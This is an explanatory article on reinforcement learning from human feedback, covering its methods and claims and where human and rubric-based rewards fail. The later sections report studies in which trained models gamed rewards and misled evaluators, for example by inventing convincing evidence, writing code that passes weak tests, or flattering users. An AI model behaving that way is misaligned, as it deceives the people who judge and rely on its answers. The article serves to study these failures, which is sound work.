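# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a route to more capable and adaptable AI: claims and limits

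## How the method works and what is claimed for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and record which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that this model scores highly. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic used versions of this method to train ChatGPT, Sparrow and Claude, respectively.

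In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and shifts toward whatever earned more. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the number. That is easy for chess but very hard for a household robot or a helpful answer to a question, and a rule that is nearly right can still produce bad behaviour. Some programs, for example, have learned to quit a game early to avoid losing points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives this difficulty as a main reason for using people's judgements instead. It also explains why asking people for judgements can work better than asking them for demonstrations. A judge only has to recognise the better of two attempts, while a system that learns from demonstrations needs good demonstrators and struggles to outdo them. People also often do not act as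 they would want a machine to act.

In 2011, two research groups independently proposed learning from human judgements. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and other researchers later extended it to summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the version built at OpenAI that became the template for chatbots.

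### The three stages

Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text. Such a model has learned a great deal, but it may respond to a question with another question, because that can be a plausible continuation of the text. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to provide the human input for training and fine-tuned GPT-3 at three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

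In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the contractors because customers did not yet send many instructions to GPT-3. After one pass through the examples, the model began to overfit, getting worse at predicting answers it had not seen. Further passes still improved the ratings people gave its output, so the researchers trained it for 16 passes. This mismatch between prediction and ratings hints at a problem with imitation as a goal.

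The next step was to train the reward model, using about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons (records of which of two answers to the same prompt is better) and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the comparisons far outnumbered the prompts. The reward model was a smaller version of the SFT model, with 6 billion parameters, altered to output a single number instead of text. A 175-billion-parameter version needed more compute and could be unstable in training.

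The link between a score and a human choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all comparisons, with $y_w$ the answer that the person preferred:

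$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In words, the loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the person actually made. If it scored the preferred answer one point higher, that pair adds 0.31 to the average; if it scored it one point lower, the pair adds 1.31. Only gaps between answers to the same prompt enter the formula. Adding 10 points to every answer to some question would change nothing, so the scores carry no absolute standard of quality, and the better of two bad answers counts as a win like any other. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, at the average score of the contractors' own example answers.)

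Reinforcement learning came last, on about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels at all. The model in training, which the field calls the policy because it amounts to a rule giving each possible answer a probability, writes an answer. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, describes this loop running over thousands or even millions of batches of prompts. The goal of the training is

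$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model it started as. The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's answers. The right-hand term subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL divergence measures that movement: it is the average, over answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. An answer that the policy gives ten times as often as before contributes $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and so must earn an extra $2.3\beta$ in score to pay for itself. The setting $\beta$ decides how dear movement is.

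The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a limited set of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring replies. InstructGPT's final version added a term that rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well, because scores on several standard tests fell without it.

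In this last stage, the reward model, not a person, scored every answer the policy wrote by predicting how a person would judge it. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and training a new reward model, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the earlier SFT models. RLHF therefore relies on the reward model to generalise during training, before the finished model faces any new situations.

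In theory, the training goal has an exact solution. The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, then rescaled so that the total is 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a one-point lead in score raises an answer's odds against a rival about 7.4-fold. The ideal result therefore reweights answers the starting model could already have written. This still allows large changes, because a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, and a large enough score can make a very rare answer common.

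Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, inverts this solution to find the scoring rule that a policy implies. Under that rule, an answer's score is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so that quantity cancels. Putting the implied scores into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself, which removes the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The update is larger when the implied scores rank the pair wrongly, and without this weighting the model could degenerate. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment,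 summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes its appeal to simpler and more stable training. A separate reward model still has advantages, because developers can test its scores independently and use it to train the policy on prompts that nobody has labelled, as InstructGPT's last stage did. Training on comparisons by either method is commonly called preference tuning.

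### What its advocates claim

The broadest claims for RLHF date from the months after ChatGPT's release. Liu (2023), in the February report *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*, wrote that RLHF could help industries such as eldercare, online education and clinical decision support get "more adaptable AI systems", because the method lets a system draw on what human experts know. The report was one author's entry for an MIT prize on the future of computing, though it is sometimes taken for an institutional finding of MIT. A longer version from March, *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Liu, 2023), repeats the sentence and gives a reason to expect adaptability: the machine learns "by abstracting from what humans value as opposed to simply imitating human behavior". The experimental result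 Liu cites alongside these claims is the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3.

More technical writers have made similar claims. Kaufmann and colleagues call RLHF a promising way to "enhance the performance and adaptability of intelligent systems", though they add that researchers dispute how well it aligns a system's goals with people's. Ouyang and colleagues were more careful. Their model followed some instructions about code and in certain languages, although both were very rare in its training. They took this to suggest that "in some cases" the desired behaviour could extend to inputs no human had supervised.

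The idea of learning from human expertise needs to be narrowed before anyone can test it. Liu describes the human teacher as a source of feedback in addition to the reward signal, but in InstructGPT the only reward signal was the prediction of human rankings. Apart from the example answers in the SFT stage, the contractors' knowledge affected the policy only by changing which answer they ranked higher. A doctor who prefers the right diagnosis for a subtle reason and a layman who prefers it for its confident tone would submit the same ranking.

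"Adaptable" is ambiguous too. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the reward can keep adjusting as the system meets new conditions, because people go on supplying feedback. That is adaptability of the training process, and it lasts as long as somebody is there to judge. Liu's applications seem to need something more, a finished system that copes with a patient or a customer unlike those in its training. The general claim then comes apart into three narrower ones:

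1. Capability: a model can do more after preference tuning than it could before.
2. Adaptability: it copes better with new situations, in the sense that its performance falls less when the situation changes.
3. Reach: the gains from tuning extend to cases that nobody judged.

The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model scores 50 on familiar tasks and 45 on unfamiliar ones, and tuning raises these scores to 80 and 60. The model has improved on unfamiliar tasks, but the generalisation gap, the difference between familiar and unfamiliar performance, has grown from 5 points to 20. The tuned model is still the better choice for unfamiliar work, but it would be wrong to expect a score there close to the 80 seen in testing.

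All three claims depend on which inputs count as familiar. The feedback distribution is the range of prompts and answers from which the judged examples came. For InstructGPT, the prompts came mostly from early customers using a trial page on OpenAI's site. About 46% of those prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas, and over 96% of the data was in English. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the training examples in subject, language, difficulty or form. This is a matter of degree, and a prompt can be new without being out of distribution. Ouyang and colleagues tested their model mainly on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, which guards against memorisation. But those customers were using the same page for much the same purposes, so the headline results are evidence about capability, or at least preference,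 and provide little evidence about reach.

### Preference, correctness and ability

One of InstructGPT's published examples shows why it matters what a test measures. The prompt contained a short program for computing binomial coefficients (the number of ways to choose $r$ things from $n$) and a question about the purpose of a list named C. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and picked none. InstructGPT produced a fluent paragraph that described the list as storing values of the binomial coefficient as the function ran through $n$ and $r$.

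Most readers would prefer InstructGPT's paragraph, but Ouyang and colleagues note that it "isn't quite correct". The list holds a row of Pascal's triangle, up to entry $r$, and each pass of the loop overwrites it with the next row. They also report that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time, so although neither printed reply is fully correct, GPT-3's poor reply is weak evidence that it couldn't answer. Asking people to choose between replies measures only their preference. Judging correctness requires checking the replies against the facts, and finding out what a model can do under favourable conditions requires many attempts or a better prompt.

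In the same study's best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model probably made much better use of what it knew, rather than knowing more than a model over a hundred times its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers put a few worked examples in front of GPT-3's prompts, so a well-chosen prompt closed part of the gap without any training.

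Elicitation means making a model reliably use an ability it already has, rather than giving it a new one. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference tuning in much these terms, as selecting desired behaviour from a model's "very wide *knowledge and abilities*". Their example is a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes but write like the rare good programmers in its training data. The difference may not matter much to a user, since a skill that shows up one time in fifty is of little use until it is made reliable. But it matters a good deal for the capability claim, because if preference tuning mostly elicits existing abilities, the base model limits what tuning can achieve, and more human judgements will not raise that limit.

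### RLHF in late 2026

When InstructGPT appeared, RLHF was nearly all that developers did to a language model after its initial training. It is now one part of a longer process. Lambert's December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three methods for that later phase: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic test of correctness, such as a proof checker or a program's unit tests. Developers repeat the preference step over many rounds on newly generated answers, and a language model often scores them, so people now provide a smaller share of the feedback.

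The largest reinforcement learning runs no longer centre on human preferences. Lambert dates the change to DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, whose experimental forerunner learned to reason through reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, without human demonstrations first. Frontier models now train as agents on something like a million task environments, and reinforcement learning as a whole takes more computing power than the initial training on text. This complicates the evidence for all three claims. A 2026 model that proves theorems or repairs software has been through preference tuning and a great deal of other training, so its successes cannot simply be credited to human judges. The useful comparisons are between the same model just before and just after the preference step, or between two models that differ only in that step. Many of the cleanest comparisons are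 several years old, from when training had fewer other parts to separate out.

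## What human judges can teach and where they mislead

The best argument for learning from human judgement is that judging is often easier than doing. Somebody who has never held a violin can usually tell which of two students plays better. A system that learns from such a judge can try things the judge could not do and keep whatever the judge likes.

Judges might help a model answer more questions correctly than they could themselves. Suppose a judge can answer fewer than half of a set of questions alone, but picks the right answer 84% of the time when shown one right and one wrong. Suppose also that the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly. If the model gives two answers to each question and the judge chooses one, both answers are right a quarter of the time and exactly one is right half of the time, so the chosen answer is right in $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.84 = 67\%$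 of cases. If the model learns to perform at that level and the process repeats, its share of right answers rises to 82% and then 92%.

The calculation assumes that the judge stays right 84% of the time as the answers change, and that the mistakes are scattered rather than concentrated on one kind of wrong answer. Training makes both assumptions less likely to hold, because it shifts the answers toward whatever the judge approves of. Judging an answer is also not always easier than writing one. Finding the flaw in a long contract, for example, may take as much knowledge as drafting it.

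### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to teach systems tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate. Simulated robots suited this aim because few people could steer a one-legged robot through a somersault joint by joint, but anyone can see whether it lands upright.

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent used ordinary reinforcement learning to raise its score from the reward model. A program picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person, who chose one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The third process kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The reward model averaged the scores of a small group of models, and the program favoured pairs on which these models differed most, although in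 some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

To measure what the method loses, the researchers took tasks that already had a score and hid the score from the agent. They compared learning from people with learning from a program that always chose the clip with the higher score, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the score itself. Most of the judges were contractors who knew only a sentence or two about the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

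On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true score, though it was less stable. People's comparisons were generally between half as useful and just as useful as the program's error-free ones. The exception was a four-legged robot named Ant, for which people's comparisons were considerably more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The true score also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder.

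The seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 comparisons each. On most of them, human feedback did about as well as the error-free program or slightly worse, and it often only matched what the program achieved with 40% fewer labels. On Space Invaders and Breakout, even the agent trained on the program's choices never caught up with ordinary reinforcement learning, so human error can't explain the whole shortfall there. On Qbert, the agent learned from the program's choices but failed to clear the first level with human ones, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. But human feedback had an advantage on Enduro, a driving game in which an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores. The human judges rewarded any progress toward overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score.

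The researchers then taught behaviours for which no score existed, judging the clips themselves. They used 900 comparisons to teach the one-legged robot, in less than an hour, to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. They used another 800 to teach a running robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro agent to drive level with other cars, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

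Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little. The results are still strong evidence for the capability claim, because the agents started from untrained behaviour and acquired skills that their judges could not have shown them. It helped a great deal that the agents could practise at length in a simulator (4 million frames of play for 1,300 comparisons in Enduro) and that judges could see success or failure on most tasks within two seconds of video.

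Human judges also had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, even with error-free labels. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and volleyed endlessly.

### How much the labels hold

The comparisons contained very little information. A choice among four responses carries at most two bits, so the 900 comparisons used to teach the backflip contained at most 225 bytes, or about three lines of plain text.

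The same sum for InstructGPT starts from how often its labellers agreed. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Suppose that each pair of answers has one shared judgement and that each labeller independently matches it with probability $p$. Two labellers agree when both match it or both miss it:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726$$

This gives $p \approx 0.84$, the figure used for the judge above. If neither answer is the favourite beforehand, the information that one label carries about the shared judgement is

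$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.36 \text{ bit}$$

A perfectly reliable label would carry one bit, so at best it takes nearly three of these labels to provide as much information.

The assumption that labellers make independent errors is optimistic. Two labellers who both like long answers will agree more often without being right more often. If they simply have different tastes, no single judgement is correct for both. Agreement is also a poor guide to skill. Ouyang and colleagues chose their training labellers with a screening test, yet a separate group who did not take the test agreed with one another more often than the screened labellers did, 77.3% of the time.

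People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again three days later. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers dropped the weaker preferences from their tests.

We can put an upper limit on the information in the whole InstructGPT ranking dataset without any of these assumptions about error. The 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine answers overlap heavily, because if A beats B and B beats C, the result for A and C adds nothing. Without ties, nine answers can come in $9! = 362{,}880$ orders, so one ranking holds at most 18.5 bits. If every one of the 33,000 prompts had nine ranked answers, the total would be about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. With four answers each, it would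 be 19 kilobytes. The largest InstructGPT model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up about 350 gigabytes, over four million times the larger of these totals.

Seventy-six kilobytes is roughly 13,000 words of plain text. That is far too little to hold InstructGPT's knowledge of history, grammar and programming, so the knowledge must have come mostly from the text OpenAI used to train the base model, with some from the contractors' example answers. It could hold a rough description of people's preferences among the ways the model could already answer. This supports the view that preference tuning mostly elicits existing abilities.

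It doesn't prove that view, though. The backflip agent could learn a new skill from 225 bytes of guidance because a physics simulator supplied the rest of the information by responding to every attempt. Similarly, the rules of chess are short, but a program can become very strong by practising with them. InstructGPT had nothing comparable to practise against. It received only a score for each attempt from the reward model, which combined the labellers' rankings with whatever the reward model had learned from its own initial training.

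### What expertise adds

Better labels seem worth getting if each one carries so little, but whether an expert's label is better depends on its purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes judgements that serve as evidence about some question from those that extend the developer's own judgement or carry authority in their own right. Expertise matters most when judgements serve as evidence. A pharmacist knows more than most people about the right dose of a drug, but has no special standing on how friendly a chatbot should sound. The paper presents Anthropic's early work as an example of the evidence model. Anthropic chose annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not for how well they agreed, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

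Crowd workers and experts disagree widely on some questions. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares ratings of summaries from crowd workers, experts and two language models. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the language models agreed with the experts much more than the median crowd worker did, by 0.41 to 0.99 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On fluency, both the crowd and the models agreed with the experts less than expected by chance.

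*What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports a similar weakness in lay ratings of emotional support. Two experts rated how much replies soothed a person, reframed the problem or endorsed the person's view. Their agreement was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsing. Agreement between lay raters ranged from 0.08 to 0.27. The two groups' figures are different statistics, so the exact size of the gap means little, but the lay ratings were clearly noisy.

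One sensible response is to ask each group about what it can judge. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors rated AI answers to 30 patient questions for accuracy, completeness and possible harm, while ten lay people rated how trustworthy, easy to understand and easy to act on the same answers were. A reward model trained on a single overall preference can't separate these qualities.

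Models may also have less to learn from ordinary ratings than they did in 2022. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), automatic judges already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and only the best human annotations can improve them further. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that reward models improved substantially when people and AI systems checked the preference data and followed clear instructions. When the data mixed opposite preferences, the reward models tended to rely on irrelevant features such as formatting. This is good evidence that careful labelling helps, but it doesn't show that the labellers need to be experts.

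#### Criteria that experts write

Experts can convey far more by writing down what a good answer needs than by choosing between two answers. HealthBench, a medical test from 2025, does this on a large scale. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, and a language model checks each answer against the criteria for its conversation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists of criteria, or rubrics, into a training reward. In the simplest version the reward is

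$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a warning about a common mistake 0.9.

One of their examples concerns a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives a total need of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the safe course is to give about 150 over the first four hours. The seven criteria include applying the formula, recommending about 150 and explaining why a full correction is risky. An answer that applied the formula to the patient's figures and then recommended all 780 units would meet one essential and one important criterion, and would score about 0.32 out of 1. It would rightly score lower than a good answer. But because the score is a weighted sum,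 the correct details would partly make up for the dangerous recommendation, and the answer would beat a cautious one that recommended 150 units and met no other criterion, which would score 0.19.

To compare ways of using expert knowledge, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
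|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| AI-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |
| AI-written criteria, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitation came last, which fits the argument that judging can teach more than demonstrating. Expert knowledge also seems to have helped, since AI-written criteria scored almost four points higher when the AI had access to a reference answer, which stood in for expert guidance. But the experts' own criteria did no better than those a language model derived from reference answers, even though HealthBench marks answers against clinicians' criteria, which should have favoured the model trained on criteria of the same kind. Experts' knowledge may therefore matter more than having them write the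 criteria. The same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the rewards and marked the test, so some of the gains may reflect its particular scoring tendencies.

Later studies suggest that a small amount of expert time can be enough to improve training, though they do not show that the expertise itself made the difference. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, had a language model grade queries against them, and combined those grades with an automatic measure of search quality. Training on this combined reward improved search results by up to 6% over training on a simple pass-or-fail reward.

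Much of that gain probably came from having a graded reward at all. Their training algorithm learns only from differences between several attempts at the same prompt. If each of eight attempts has a 10% chance of passing, all eight fail 43% of the time, and then the algorithm learns nothing from that prompt. The graded reward distinguished between attempts in 44% of groups of attempts, compared with 6.5% for the pass-or-fail reward. A graded reward from a non-expert might have helped nearly as much, but the researchers didn't try one.

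*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Training on about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt raised the average score from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers used the same 81 prompts to pick the best version of the model and to measure the gain. None of these experiments compared two otherwise identical models, one trained on experts' judgements and the other on lay people's. That comparison would most directly test the claim that human expertise makes systems more capable.

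#### Corrections from robot operators

Robots make it easier to separate an expert's demonstrations from an expert's judgements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robots first learned from demonstrations, then practised. People recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and on some attempts an expert operator took over to correct a mistake. A second model learned to predict how many steps remained before success. The developers used its predictions to mark which actions had helped, but marked every expert correction as helpful.

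Practice of this kind more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures by about half. The corrections were only part of the reason. Amin and colleagues found that corrections mostly fixed large mistakes and got the robot past steps it would not have discovered alone. Corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed, because taking control interrupts the robot and even experts do it inconsistently.

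On a simpler task, folding T-shirts and shorts, the robots improved without corrections. Two rounds of practice, with people judging success, raised the rate of successful folds by 50%. In another test, the researchers laid a shirt out in a way that often led the robot to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. These results favour the original argument, in that a person who reliably recognises a well-folded shirt can help a robot improve beyond what that person's corrections would teach. They also depend on conditions much like those of the backflip, since the robot could practise with real cloth and anyone could check the outcome.

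### Approval without correctness

A consistent bias does much more damage than random error, because training can turn a modest preference among judges into the model's usual behaviour. Suppose people prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives the wrong answer a score lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With the penalty setting $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the persuasive answer by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. If the starting model gave one such answer for every 50 correct ones, the trained model would give slightly more persuasive wrong answers than correct ones.

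In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this by measuring approval and correctness separately. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, another model of the same size wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

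The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models. One had learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI systems. For programming, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest available tests, which imitated the simple checks evaluators had used in a pilot study. This reward correlated with human ratings (0.59) nearly as strongly as the evaluators' ratings correlated with one another (0.63).

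| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, picked out passages that seemed to support its answer and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that people struggled to read, so they relied on running tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the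 evaluator's first test. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

Giving the judges more time was not enough to fix this. One of the reading rewards came from people who had no time limit, and it still raised approval of wrong answers by 24 points. This does not settle whether better judges would help, because the failure could have come from the reward model's errors rather than from those of the people it imitated. The paper's description of the training data lists the question, the options and the argument as inputs to that reward model, but not the passage, so the model may have been unable to check quotations.

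When Wen and colleagues also trained both models on actual correctness, the models got more questions right, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. The problem was therefore the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself. But developers can reward actual correctness only when they already have the answers or an automatic test, and human approval adds little in those cases.

Judges can also be given help. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model named CriticGPT to point out errors in code. McAleese and colleagues, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reported that people preferred its critiques to human ones for 63% of naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT sometimes flagged problems that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than it did alone, and they found about as many bugs. This supports the idea that help improves judgments of code, where a reader can check a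 specific criticism. But Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisted judging hasn't tested it on errors that mislead people, which are the ones that matter here.

### Agreeing with the user

Users also judge answers, and they can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. The assistants wrongly admitted mistakes when challenged and shifted their feedback to suit the user's opinion. In a widely used set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models both sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Wen and colleagues note that the answers in the human part of that study came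 from a model explicitly instructed to deceive, so that part doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such answers.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. Participants still rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would therefore reward the sycophancy that caused these harms.

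Something close to this happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes that had each looked useful, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

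The case gives some support to the idea that better judges would help. A trial with a small group of users had gone well, but some expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The experts had noticed a problem that the users' ratings missed, but their impression was vague and easy to overrule. A written criterion against flattery would have been harder to ignore, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

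### Whether better criteria solve the problem

Charm and confidence should help an answer less when judges mark it against detailed criteria than when they just pick the better answer. Detailed criteria can still fail if the judge gives undeserved credit or if the list leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two failures by training models with rubrics on medical and scientific questions, then having three stronger AI judges mark the answers again.

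They first compared a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular points in training, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of that credit that all three stronger judges rejected. With the weak checker, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with the weak checker peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end.

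The two checkers made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated claims as present when the answer only hinted at them, and accepted statements on roughly the right topic. Using the better checker therefore removed most of the false credit, but what remained had the same causes. The stronger judges were also AI models, and they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

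Missing criteria proved harder to deal with. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, even with the strong checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the model from before this training on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but much wordier and less accurate.

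The survey traces this to the criteria. About 90% of the marks went to criteria that required an answer to include something, so the model learned to pack in more claims. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly omitting some criteria during training to make a rubric harder to exploit. That might stop a model from tailoring its answers to particular criteria, but it can't add criteria that nobody wrote. One criterion in the survey's example requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. That is real medical knowledge, but the model earns the mark for including it even if the surrounding sentences are false.

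## The reward model on answers it was not trained on

Better judges and criteria would not remove every error from the reward, because the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons and then has to score answers that no person has judged. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways the material can be new in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In a prompt shift, the questions change, as when a reward model trained on requests for emails has to score tax advice. In a response shift, the questions stay the same but the answers come from a different source, such as a newer model.

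Developers can reduce prompt shift by collecting prompts like the ones users will send. Response shift is harder to avoid, because training is meant to change the policy's answers.

### How training produces unfamiliar answers

Suppose the answers people judged ran from 100 to 300 words, and people tended to prefer the longer of two answers because it was usually more complete. The reward model learns to add half a point for every 100 words. At the start of training, the policy's answers average 200 words, and each batch includes some of 150 and some of 250. The 250-word answers score a quarter of a point above average, so the update makes answers like them more likely, and the average length gradually rises.

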